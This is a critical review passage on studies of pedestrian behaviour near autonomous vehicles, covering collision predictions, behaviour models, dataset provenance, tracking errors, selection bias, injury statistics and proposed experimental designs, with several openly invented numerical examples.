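*Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* (Alozi and Hussein, 2022) applies extreme value theory to AV recordings from nuScenes, made by two cars in Boston and Singapore, and from the ride-hailing company Lyft's cars in Palo Alto, California. The recordings cover 5.5 hours and 129 km of driving in total. Alozi's doctoral dissertation, *Steering the Future* (2023), includes the full paper.

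Alozi and Hussein found 726 conflicts between an AV and a pedestrian, each with a post-encroachment time (PET) or time to collision (TTC) under 5 s. They predicted 4.0 pedestrian collisions per million km from the PETs and 5.5 from the TTCs. After they accounted for turning, speed and city, the predictions fell to 2.3 and 3.7. For comparison, they quote collision rates for human-driven vehicles of 0.03 per million km in Florida, 0.08 in Texas and 0.96 in the city of Vancouver. They call the risk to pedestrians alarming.

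The method can't support that conclusion from only 129 km of driving. The interval for the PET estimate of 4.0 runs from 0 to 17.4, which includes all three human-driven rates. Scaling the results to a million km also means multiplying them by more than 7,700. AVs tested in California had a reported rate of about 0.21 pedestrian collisions per million km, less than a tenth of the lowest prediction. Alozi and Hussein point out that human test drivers often prevented collisions there, and that the Californian mileage includes highways with few pedestrians.

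The published calculation multiplies the probability that a single event is a collision by the ratio of the distances, but not by the number of events. The PET model used 31 near misses, so by the published definitions its estimate should be at least 31 times higher, about 125 collisions per million km. The published parameters (*ξ* = −0.194, *σ* = 0.181 and a threshold of 1.85 s) would also make any PET below about 0.9 s impossible, yet the shortest PET in the data was 0.09 s. The absolute figures are therefore too unreliable for any comparison.

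Alozi and Hussein used data on human-driven vehicles only to test the method. Cameras at six junctions in Bellevue, Washington, had recorded 6,072 conflicts between pedestrians and human-driven vehicles over 83.6 hours. From these, the model predicted about two collisions over five years, and police records showed five. It correctly predicted none at three of the junctions, but guessing zero for every junction would also have been right at those three. According to the dissertation, no comparison with the AVs is intended. The cameras covered only junctions with traffic lights, while the AVs drove through all sorts of streets.

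Alozi and Hussein noted that pedestrians in the AV videos "seemed to clearly hesitate" in numerous conflicts, but they didn't count how often this happened near either AVs or HDVs. Hulse's comparison figures show that people hesitate in front of HDVs too.

In *Active Road User Interactions With Autonomous Vehicles*, Alozi and Hussein later extended the method to cyclists and to more than 1,500 hours of recordings from Canada, the United States and Singapore. The additional data should narrow the intervals considerably. Again, all the conflicts involved AVs, so the results can show which encounters with AVs are riskiest but not whether HDVs would have done better in the same places.

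### Working back from movements to preferences

*How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?* (Alozi and Hussein, 2024) examines people's movements rather than collisions. It uses 1,492 hours of recordings from the United States and excludes encounters in which a test driver intervened, which makes it more likely that people were responding to the computer's driving.

Pu and colleagues chose a scoring rule and trained a simulated pedestrian to do well by it. Alozi and Hussein instead used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with recorded movements and looks for the scoring rule that best explains them. If pedestrians walking towards an AV keep swerving to stay 2 m away, for example, the rule has to reward distance and penalise detours only slightly. They worked out separate rules for people moving in the same direction as the AV, coming towards it, crossing, and meeting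 an AV that was turning left or right.

They then simulated people who followed these rules. The simulations correctly predicted the evasive action in 81 to 84% of encounters in which the person and the AV both moved along the road. For crossing and turning encounters, the simulated safety measures were off by 12 to 17% on average. Cyclists tended to be less cautious than pedestrians, and AVs mostly slowed down and kept their distance. But the AVs' behaviour was sometimes inconsistent, and Alozi and Hussein report that this led people to make risky evasive manoeuvres.

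That last result suggests that the driving itself can cause evasive manoeuvres, whatever people believe about AVs. It fits Rothenbücher and colleagues' impression that people mostly keep to their usual habits until the car does something odd. However, the study covers only encounters with AVs. Cyclists may be less cautious than pedestrians around all vehicles, and human drivers can be inconsistent too. Applying the same method to people around HDVs would give a second set of scoring rules to compare with the first.

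### Speeding up or slowing down in the road

In *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026) studied people who were already crossing. Both had worked on the Newcastle and Toronto risk profiles. They again used nuScenes, where they found 137 adults who crossed in front of the recording vehicle away from junctions. They divided the crossings into 1,875 one-second steps and modelled whether the person sped up or slowed down at each step.

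The model combines a standard choice model, in which each influence has a weight, with a small neural network that captures effects the weights miss. According to the weights, pedestrians tended to slow down when they and the AV were approaching each other quickly, and to speed up when the AV was rapidly growing larger in their view. An AV in front of them made them speed up, presumably to get out of its way, but if it had already been a threat three seconds earlier, they were more likely to slow down. They were also more likely to speed up when they still had a long way to go.

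These are plausible evasive manoeuvres, but the model predicts them poorly. It was right in 58% of the steps that Al-Haideri and Farooq held out for testing, and always guessing "slow down" would have been right in 52%. The way they defined the two choices probably explains much of this. They divided the distance a person covered in one second by the distance she would have covered at her current speed. A ratio below 0.99 counted as slowing down and one above 0.99 as speeding up. Someone who walks at a steady pace has a ratio close to 1, so a tracking error of a centimetre or two can change her group. A third category for people who kept their pace would have avoided this problem.

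The weights are also less certain than they look. Al-Haideri and Farooq report a standard error of 0.013 for the weight on a risk measure that ranges from 0 to 1. With 1,312 training steps, the standard error in an ordinary choice model couldn't be much below 0.11. The published errors may describe how much the weights varied when the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same data. The steps also aren't independent, since each person contributed about 14 of them. Al-Haideri and Farooq call the interpretation tentative.

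The researchers did not model crossings in front of HDVs. People might rush to clear the path of any fast-approaching car, or slow down when any car comes from behind. The nuScenes recordings also track other vehicles, so the researchers could run the same model on people crossing in front of those. But with only 137 people near the recording vehicle, they would be able to detect only large differences between the two groups.

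## What else could produce a difference between the two kinds of vehicle

If the same analysis found a clear difference between pedestrians near the recording vehicle and pedestrians near ordinary cars, their beliefs about AVs would be only one possible cause. The two groups also meet cars that drive differently, often on different kinds of street, and the sensors track the two groups with different accuracy. In some datasets it isn't clear whether a person or the automated system was driving the recording vehicle.

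### Who was driving the recording vehicle

Pu and colleagues' comparison relies on Argoverse 2, a dataset that the company Argo AI built from recordings made in 2020 and 2021. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the source as "a fleet of autonomous vehicles" in "normal fleet operations", but neither the paper nor its attached datasheet states whether software or a person was driving. The dataset's official page, Argoverse's *Overview*, describes the cars as "fully integrated with Argo AI self-driving technology", which would also be true of a car with the system switched off.

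Argo AI's normal operations included both manual and automated driving. According to Deadline Detroit's *When autonomous car testers in Detroit grab the wheel back and why*, staff first drove through each new city manually to gather map data, and only then tested in automated mode. Each test car carried two trained test drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021). Test drivers are most likely to take over in difficult situations, and Argo AI picked difficult situations for the dataset, so human driving may be more common in the published scenes than in the fleet's ordinary mileage.

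Researchers who use the Argoverse 2 data tend to assume that the computer was driving. *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) lists automated driving as a requirement for choosing a dataset and marks Argoverse 2 as meeting it, without citing a source. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also lists the dataset's mode as "Autonomous".

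The same uncertainty affects other datasets. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies both nuScenes and Waymo's motion data as unlabelled mixtures of human and automated driving. Li, Jiao and colleagues count Waymo's data as automated and nuScenes as not automated. If either classification of nuScenes is right, some of the pedestrians in Alozi and Hussein's collision predictions and in Al-Haideri and Farooq's crossing model encountered a human-driven car.

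If a person drove the automated vehicle in 30% of encounters (an invented figure), a one-second difference caused by the computer's driving would be measured as 0.7 s. Any effect of the roof sensors would remain in full, because the car carried them in both modes. Pedestrians also saw somebody in the driver's seat in both modes, so the sensors and the fleet's markings were the main clues that the car was unusual.

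### How AVs drive

Li, Jiao and colleagues searched Argoverse 2 for encounters at junctions in which two road users' paths crossed or merged. They found 5,337 crossing encounters that involved the recording vehicle and 16,094 that didn't. The recording vehicles braked earlier and more softly than human drivers. When a pedestrian went first, the recording vehicle reached her crossing point an average of 5.55 s after she did, compared with 3.89 s for human-driven vehicles. Almost all of that 1.66 s difference comes from the vehicle, because the pedestrian has already passed that point.

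A difference in driving can easily change how pedestrians move. Suppose people walk 0.5 m/s faster when a car hasn't clearly given way, and otherwise behave the same near every car. If AVs always gave way and HDVs did so 80% of the time, as at the Italian zebra crossing, people would walk 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 m/s faster on average near HDVs, which is half the difference Pu and colleagues recorded. The 0.5 m/s is invented, but it is smaller than the difference between a normal walk and a jog. In the Delft experiment, the joystick's slower approach changed the critical gap far more than the newspaper or the signs did.

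Driving style also varies between companies. Rahmani and colleagues compared Waymo's and Lyft's AVs at junctions with stop signs on every approach and found notable differences. Both fleets generally kept larger safety margins than human drivers, but the researchers warn that this caution can surprise nearby drivers. The study covered only encounters between vehicles.

AVs aren't always the more cautious vehicles near pedestrians either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a column by Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who in one week recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler's tally has no matching count for human drivers, so it can't show which kind of vehicle yields more often. But someone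 who crosses there every day has more reason to be wary of AVs than someone who lives beside the Italian shuttle, which always gave way.

One company's cars also change over time. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023 and compared them with Waymo's published recordings, which date from before 2021. The robotaxis followed other cars more closely and braked more abruptly than the cars in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from newer software, different streets, or the smoothing that Waymo applied to its data. This is a reason to treat each finding about "AVs" as applying to one fleet in one period.

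### Pedestrians who let the car go first

When the vehicle goes first and the pedestrian follows, the vehicle has less influence on the timing. Li, Jiao and colleagues found that the average PET in these encounters was 0.46 s longer behind the recording vehicle (3.88 s) than behind HDVs (3.42 s). They conclude that some pedestrians are more cautious around AVs, or possibly more curious about them. They checked two confounds. The share of pedestrians who came from the left was similar (41.9% for the recording vehicle and 45.3% for HDVs), and so were the vehicles' speeds before the encounter.

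The researchers report no such change in human drivers who let the recording vehicle go first. If true, that would suggest pedestrians react to AVs in a way that drivers don't, but the two conclusions come from different tests. For drivers, they compared only PETs below 4 s. For pedestrians, they compared PETs of any length, and the difference is mostly in the long ones.

The averages for drivers are less clear-cut. Where two vehicles' paths simply crossed, drivers who went second left an average gap of 3.87 s behind the recording vehicle and 3.45 s behind another HDV. That 0.42 s difference is close to the pedestrians' 0.46 s, but in the other three types of encounter between vehicles, the differences were 0.16 s or less. The pedestrians may really have been more cautious, but something about the data may also make long gaps easier to find around the recording vehicle.

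### Tracking from a distance

Differences in track length could produce a difference in the results. If a pedestrian crosses 6 s after a car has passed, the analysis includes the encounter only if the file contains both the car as it passes and the pedestrian 6 s later. The recording vehicle is in the file for all 11 s of every scene, but the average track in Argoverse 2 lasts only 5.16 s. Other road users drop out when they leave the sensors' range or something blocks the view. Long gaps behind other cars are therefore more likely to be missing from the data, which would shorten the average PET for HDVs even if pedestrians behaved identically around both kinds of vehicle.

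Measurement accuracy also differs. The recording vehicle measures its own motion with instruments but estimates everyone else's from lidar and cameras. Li, Jiao and colleagues compared recorded speeds with speeds calculated from successive positions. In the raw data, the two differed by an average of 0.32 m/s for the recording vehicle and 3.30 m/s for other vehicles. After cleaning, the average differences were 0.01 and 0.30 m/s.

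These errors affect any measure that depends on the car's speed. An ordinary car 30 m away at 8 m/s will arrive in 3.75 s. Overestimating its speed by 0.30 m/s changes that to about 3.6 s, which is tolerable. Overestimating it by 3.30 m/s changes it to about 2.7 s, which could change whether the encounter counts as a near-collision.

Li, Jiao and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the pedestrians' tracks. But a pedestrian in front of the recording vehicle is a few metres from its sensors, while one in front of another car may be 50 m away and partly hidden behind it. Tracks near HDVs are therefore probably noisier, and accelerations are especially sensitive to noise. To calculate one from positions, a researcher takes three successive positions and divides by the square of the time step:

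*a* = (*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₃) / (0.1 s)²

If each position has an independent error of 1 cm, the typical error in *a* is √6 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2.4 m/s². Pu and colleagues' two groups differed by 1.5 m/s² in average acceleration, so larger position errors from a slightly worse view of the people near other cars could produce the whole difference. Argo AI smoothed the positions before publishing them, which reduces this effect by an unknown amount.

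The positions have another fault, which could create false evasive manoeuvres. In the first and last 1.5 s of every scene, the speeds implied by the positions fall by about half. A pedestrian walking steadily at 1.3 m/s would appear to slow by about 0.65 m/s as the scene ends, which is more than Pu and colleagues' threshold for yielding, a drop of 0.5 m/s. Their rules for removing outliers would not catch this. The recorded speeds don't have this fault, so it affects only researchers who work from positions.

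### Streets and scenes

Argo AI's researchers looked for scenes that would be hard for prediction software instead of sampling at random. Wilson and colleagues describe a program that scored each road user's track on five criteria: the type of road user, how sharply it turned or changed speed, how complex the street was, how crowded the surroundings were, and the road user's relation to the recording vehicle. Tracks that crossed the recording vehicle's intended route scored higher on the last criterion.

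Such scoring can inflate the number of evasive manoeuvres. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians who cross in front of a car stop suddenly, and that a sudden stop doubles the chance that a scene gets into the dataset. Those pedestrians would then make up 9.5% of the crossing pedestrians in the data (10 of every 105). This would affect both kinds of vehicle, but perhaps not equally, because only encounters with the recording vehicle also earn points when the pedestrian crosses that vehicle's route.

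The two groups also come from different mixtures of places. Each scene contains one recording vehicle and anywhere from zero to dozens of other vehicles, so busy junctions supply most of the encounters with HDVs. Suppose half the scenes come from quiet streets with two other cars each, and half from busy junctions with twenty. Each vehicle meets one pedestrian, and people walk at 1.1 m/s on the quiet streets and 1.3 m/s at the junctions, whatever car is coming. The average walking speed would then be 1.2 m/s near the recording vehicles and about 1.28 m/s near the HDVs.

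| | Encounters on quiet streets | Encounters at busy junctions | Average walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording vehicle | 50% | 50% | 1.20 m/s |
| Other vehicles | 9% | 91% | 1.28 m/s |

People would seem to walk 0.08 m/s more slowly near the recording vehicle even though nobody reacted to it. Adding the 0.10 m/s from the yielding example gives 0.18 m/s, nearly all of the 0.20 m/s difference in Pu and colleagues' data. The 0.08 and 0.10 are invented, so this example shows only that modest confounds could be enough to produce such a difference.

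The vehicles also differ in size. Argo AI used identical Ford Fusion Hybrids, mid-sized saloons with roof sensors, while the other vehicles range from small cars to buses. Pedestrians may well give a bus more room. A researcher could remove some of these problems by comparing people in the same scene, where the city, weather and hour are the same, and by leaving out vehicles much larger or smaller than a Fusion.

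Several groups used AV recordings to study car-following and reported that human drivers follow AVs more closely than they follow other cars. Li, Jiao and colleagues cite a later analysis, by a team that included Jiao, which found that traffic conditions and the leading vehicle's movements could account for the shorter distances without any change in the drivers' behaviour.

### Counting only near-collisions

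If researchers study only near-collisions, pedestrians who behave the same near both kinds of vehicle can appear to behave differently, even with perfect tracks from identical streets. This happens because whether an encounter becomes a near-collision depends on the vehicle as well as the pedestrian.

In an invented example, 1,000 pedestrians meet HDVs and another 1,000 meet AVs. In each group, 400 slow down and 600 walk on. With HDVs, 10% of the pedestrians who slow down and 20% of those who walk on have a near-collision. AVs brake earlier, so the rate is 10% whether pedestrians slow down or walk on.

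| | Pedestrian slowed | Pedestrian walked on | Total | Share who slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters, either vehicle | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Near-collisions with HDVs | 40 | 120 | 160 | 25% |
| Near-collisions with AVs | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

The AVs' early braking prevented many of the near-collisions that pedestrians who kept walking would otherwise have had. Those pedestrians are missing from the AV near-collision data, which raises the share who slowed down. In the near-collisions, 40% of pedestrians slowed down for AVs and 25% for HDVs, so a researcher who had only those data might wrongly conclude that people are more cautious around AVs.

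The distortion can even reverse a real difference. Suppose pedestrians are bolder near AVs, so only 300 of the 1,000 slow down and 700 walk on. At the same 10% rate, the near-collisions involve 30 people who slowed and 70 who didn't. People who slowed then make up 30% of the near-collisions, still more than the 25% for HDVs.

The pedestrians in Pu and colleagues' simulations yielded more often to the recording vehicle than to other vehicles, as this mechanism would produce. The training data came only from events with a TTC below 5 s, so early-braking vehicles would have dropped out of it in the same way. The published figures don't include the encounters that stayed safe, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference this explains.

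Li, Jiao and colleagues' method has a subtler version of the problem. They kept an encounter only if the pedestrian or the vehicle accelerated or braked at more than 1 m/s². If a pedestrian walks steadily across while a human driver brakes for her at 2 m/s², the encounter counts. If an AV brakes earlier, at 0.9 m/s², the encounter is left out unless the pedestrian changes speed abruptly. Because AVs brake more softly, this rule would tend to leave out the calmest pedestrians near AVs.

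Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting encounters based on something that happens before either side reacts. For example, they could include every pedestrian who reaches the kerb while a vehicle is about 60 m away, then record what the pedestrian does and what follows. Near-collisions would be one of the outcomes, and safe encounters would also be counted.

### Fewer injuries

Robotaxi companies have much better data on collisions than on pedestrians' behaviour. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, regardless of fault, than expected from human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles (91 million km). Real collisions are far stronger evidence about safety than the predictions Alozi and Hussein extrapolated from 129 km of driving. Waymo has an interest in the result, but even a much smaller reduction would be important.

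The figure still can't show whether pedestrians act differently near AVs. In a simple model, the number of injuries depends on how many pedestrians a vehicle meets, how often they take a risk, and how often the vehicle fails to prevent the collision. If the number of meetings is the same, the last two factors must multiply to 0.08 of the human level. Very different behaviour would fit:

| Pedestrians' risk-taking near AVs, compared with HDVs | How often the AV must fail, compared with a human driver |
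|---|---|
| Half as often | 16% as often, or about 1 in 6 |
| Equally often | 8% as often, or about 1 in 12 |
| Twice as often | 4% as often, or 1 in 25 |

Pedestrians could thus have become twice as bold, in line with Millard-Ball's argument, while injuries still fell by 92%. They could instead have become more careful and prevented some of the collisions themselves. When a robotaxi drove past Fowler at the crosswalk, he waited and nobody was hurt, so the encounter would count in the company's favour in injury statistics, even though he had priority.

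Other comparisons of crash rates mix different kinds of event. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that AVs still fall well short of human safety by comparing human drivers in the United States, who had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, with AVs tested in California in 2024, which had about 453 disengagements per million miles. In a disengagement, the computer stops driving and a person takes over, and most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. The comparison is even less informative about pedestrians because it doesn't separate out events that involved them.

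### Designs that separate the causes

In an ordinary comparison on the street, the two kinds of car differ in both driving and appearance. Separating the two effects takes all four combinations of driving and appearance. The figures below are invented and show how many pedestrians out of 100 hesitate.

| | A person drives | A computer drives |
|---|---|---|
| No visible sensors | 10 | 7 |
| Visible sensors | 12 | 9 |

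In this example, 10 in every 100 pedestrians hesitate near an ordinary car. The sensors make two more hesitate and the computer's driving makes three fewer hesitate, so 9 in 100 hesitate near an AV. Because the two effects mostly cancel, a comparison of AVs with ordinary cars shows a difference of only one pedestrian in 100. If a test driver controls the sensor-equipped car in 30% of encounters, the figure for that car becomes 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 12 = 9.9, and the difference practically disappears.

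Researchers could compare the two cells in the left-hand column by putting dummy sensors on a human-driven car. The same drivers would take the same car along the same streets, with a fake lidar unit on the roof on randomly chosen days, and cameras would film the pedestrians. Ideally the drivers wouldn't know whether the unit was there, since they might drive more carefully in a car that attracts attention. The Stanford hidden-driver car carried sensors and had a person at the controls, but the researchers never ran it without the sensors. Ackermans and colleagues used this design in virtual reality, and Colley and colleagues used it in online videos.

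On a street, an 80% chance of detecting an increase in hesitation from 10% to 12% would require about 3,800 encounters with each version of the car, by the standard formula. At one encounter a minute, that is about 64 hours of driving per version. A larger effect would need far fewer encounters, because the number required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

Another design uses one car in both modes and compares the two cells in the bottom row. The car keeps its sensors and a person stays in the driver's seat, but a coin toss before each lap decides whether the computer or the person drives. The Chemnitz shuttle study came close to this, but the team only simulated the modes, so its result reflects the label more than real differences in driving.

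Li, Wang and colleagues' PAVE dataset records whether each car was in automated or manual mode. It contains over 140 hours of data, more than 100 of them automated, from production cars by five makers, including Tesla and XPeng, in China and the United States. The drivers stayed at the wheel, and the systems are mostly driver assistance that needs supervision. Pedestrians would have had little chance of telling the modes apart, so a difference in their behavior between modes would mostly reflect how the car was driven.

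For each 11-second segment, PAVE contains the car's path and images from only one moment, so it can show how each mode drives near pedestrians but not how the pedestrians move. The automated and manual modes may also have been used in different places. Drivers who choose when to switch the system on may prefer to use it on easier roads. Assigning the mode at random would prevent this.

Researchers can match vehicle motion in existing recordings. For example, if a pedestrian reaches the kerb when an AV is 40 m away and travelling at 8 m/s, they look for another pedestrian who reaches the kerb with an HDV at the same distance and speed on a similar street, then compare whether the two cross. Alternatively, they can give more weight to the HDV encounters that resemble the AV ones, which Li, Jiao and colleagues recommend as an improvement on their own rough check.

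The match should use only what happened before the pedestrian reacted. If researchers also matched on how hard the car braked afterwards, they would be selecting on something the pedestrian had influenced, and the problem with near-collisions would return. Matching also can't balance what the file doesn't contain, such as whether the car had slowed before the 11 s began. The Leeds headset experiment avoided these problems by giving the occupied car and the empty one the same programmed motion, and found no clear difference in crossing.

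None of these designs shows what kind of vehicle pedestrians thought they had met. Interviews after crossing could help, but nobody asked the people in Argoverse 2 whether they noticed the sensors. Wilson and colleagues write that the people weren't notified of the recording, although the vehicles were well marked and had "obvious cameras and lidar sensors". The company also blurred faces, so nobody can go back and ask them now.

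In a new study, interviewers could stop a random sample of people just after they cross, begin with an open question as the Stanford team did, and match each answer to the video of that person's crossing. They should also stop people who encountered an ordinary car, because some of them will report seeing sensors that weren't there.

People's beliefs about AVs can strongly affect how they respond to them. According to car-following research described by Rahmani and colleagues, drivers' reactions depended on their trust in AV technology rather than on how the AV drove. Only drivers who trusted the technology followed AVs more closely.

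People who look carefully at cars probably cross more carefully too, so comparing pedestrians who noticed the sensors with those who didn't could mislead. Researchers can instead combine the interviews with the dummy sensors. Suppose the sensors lengthen the average critical gap by 0.15 s, and 30% of people notice them. If sensors can affect only the people who notice them, the average effect on those people is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5 s. The 0.15 s comes from a fair comparison because the days are chosen at random, and the 30% comes from the interviews.
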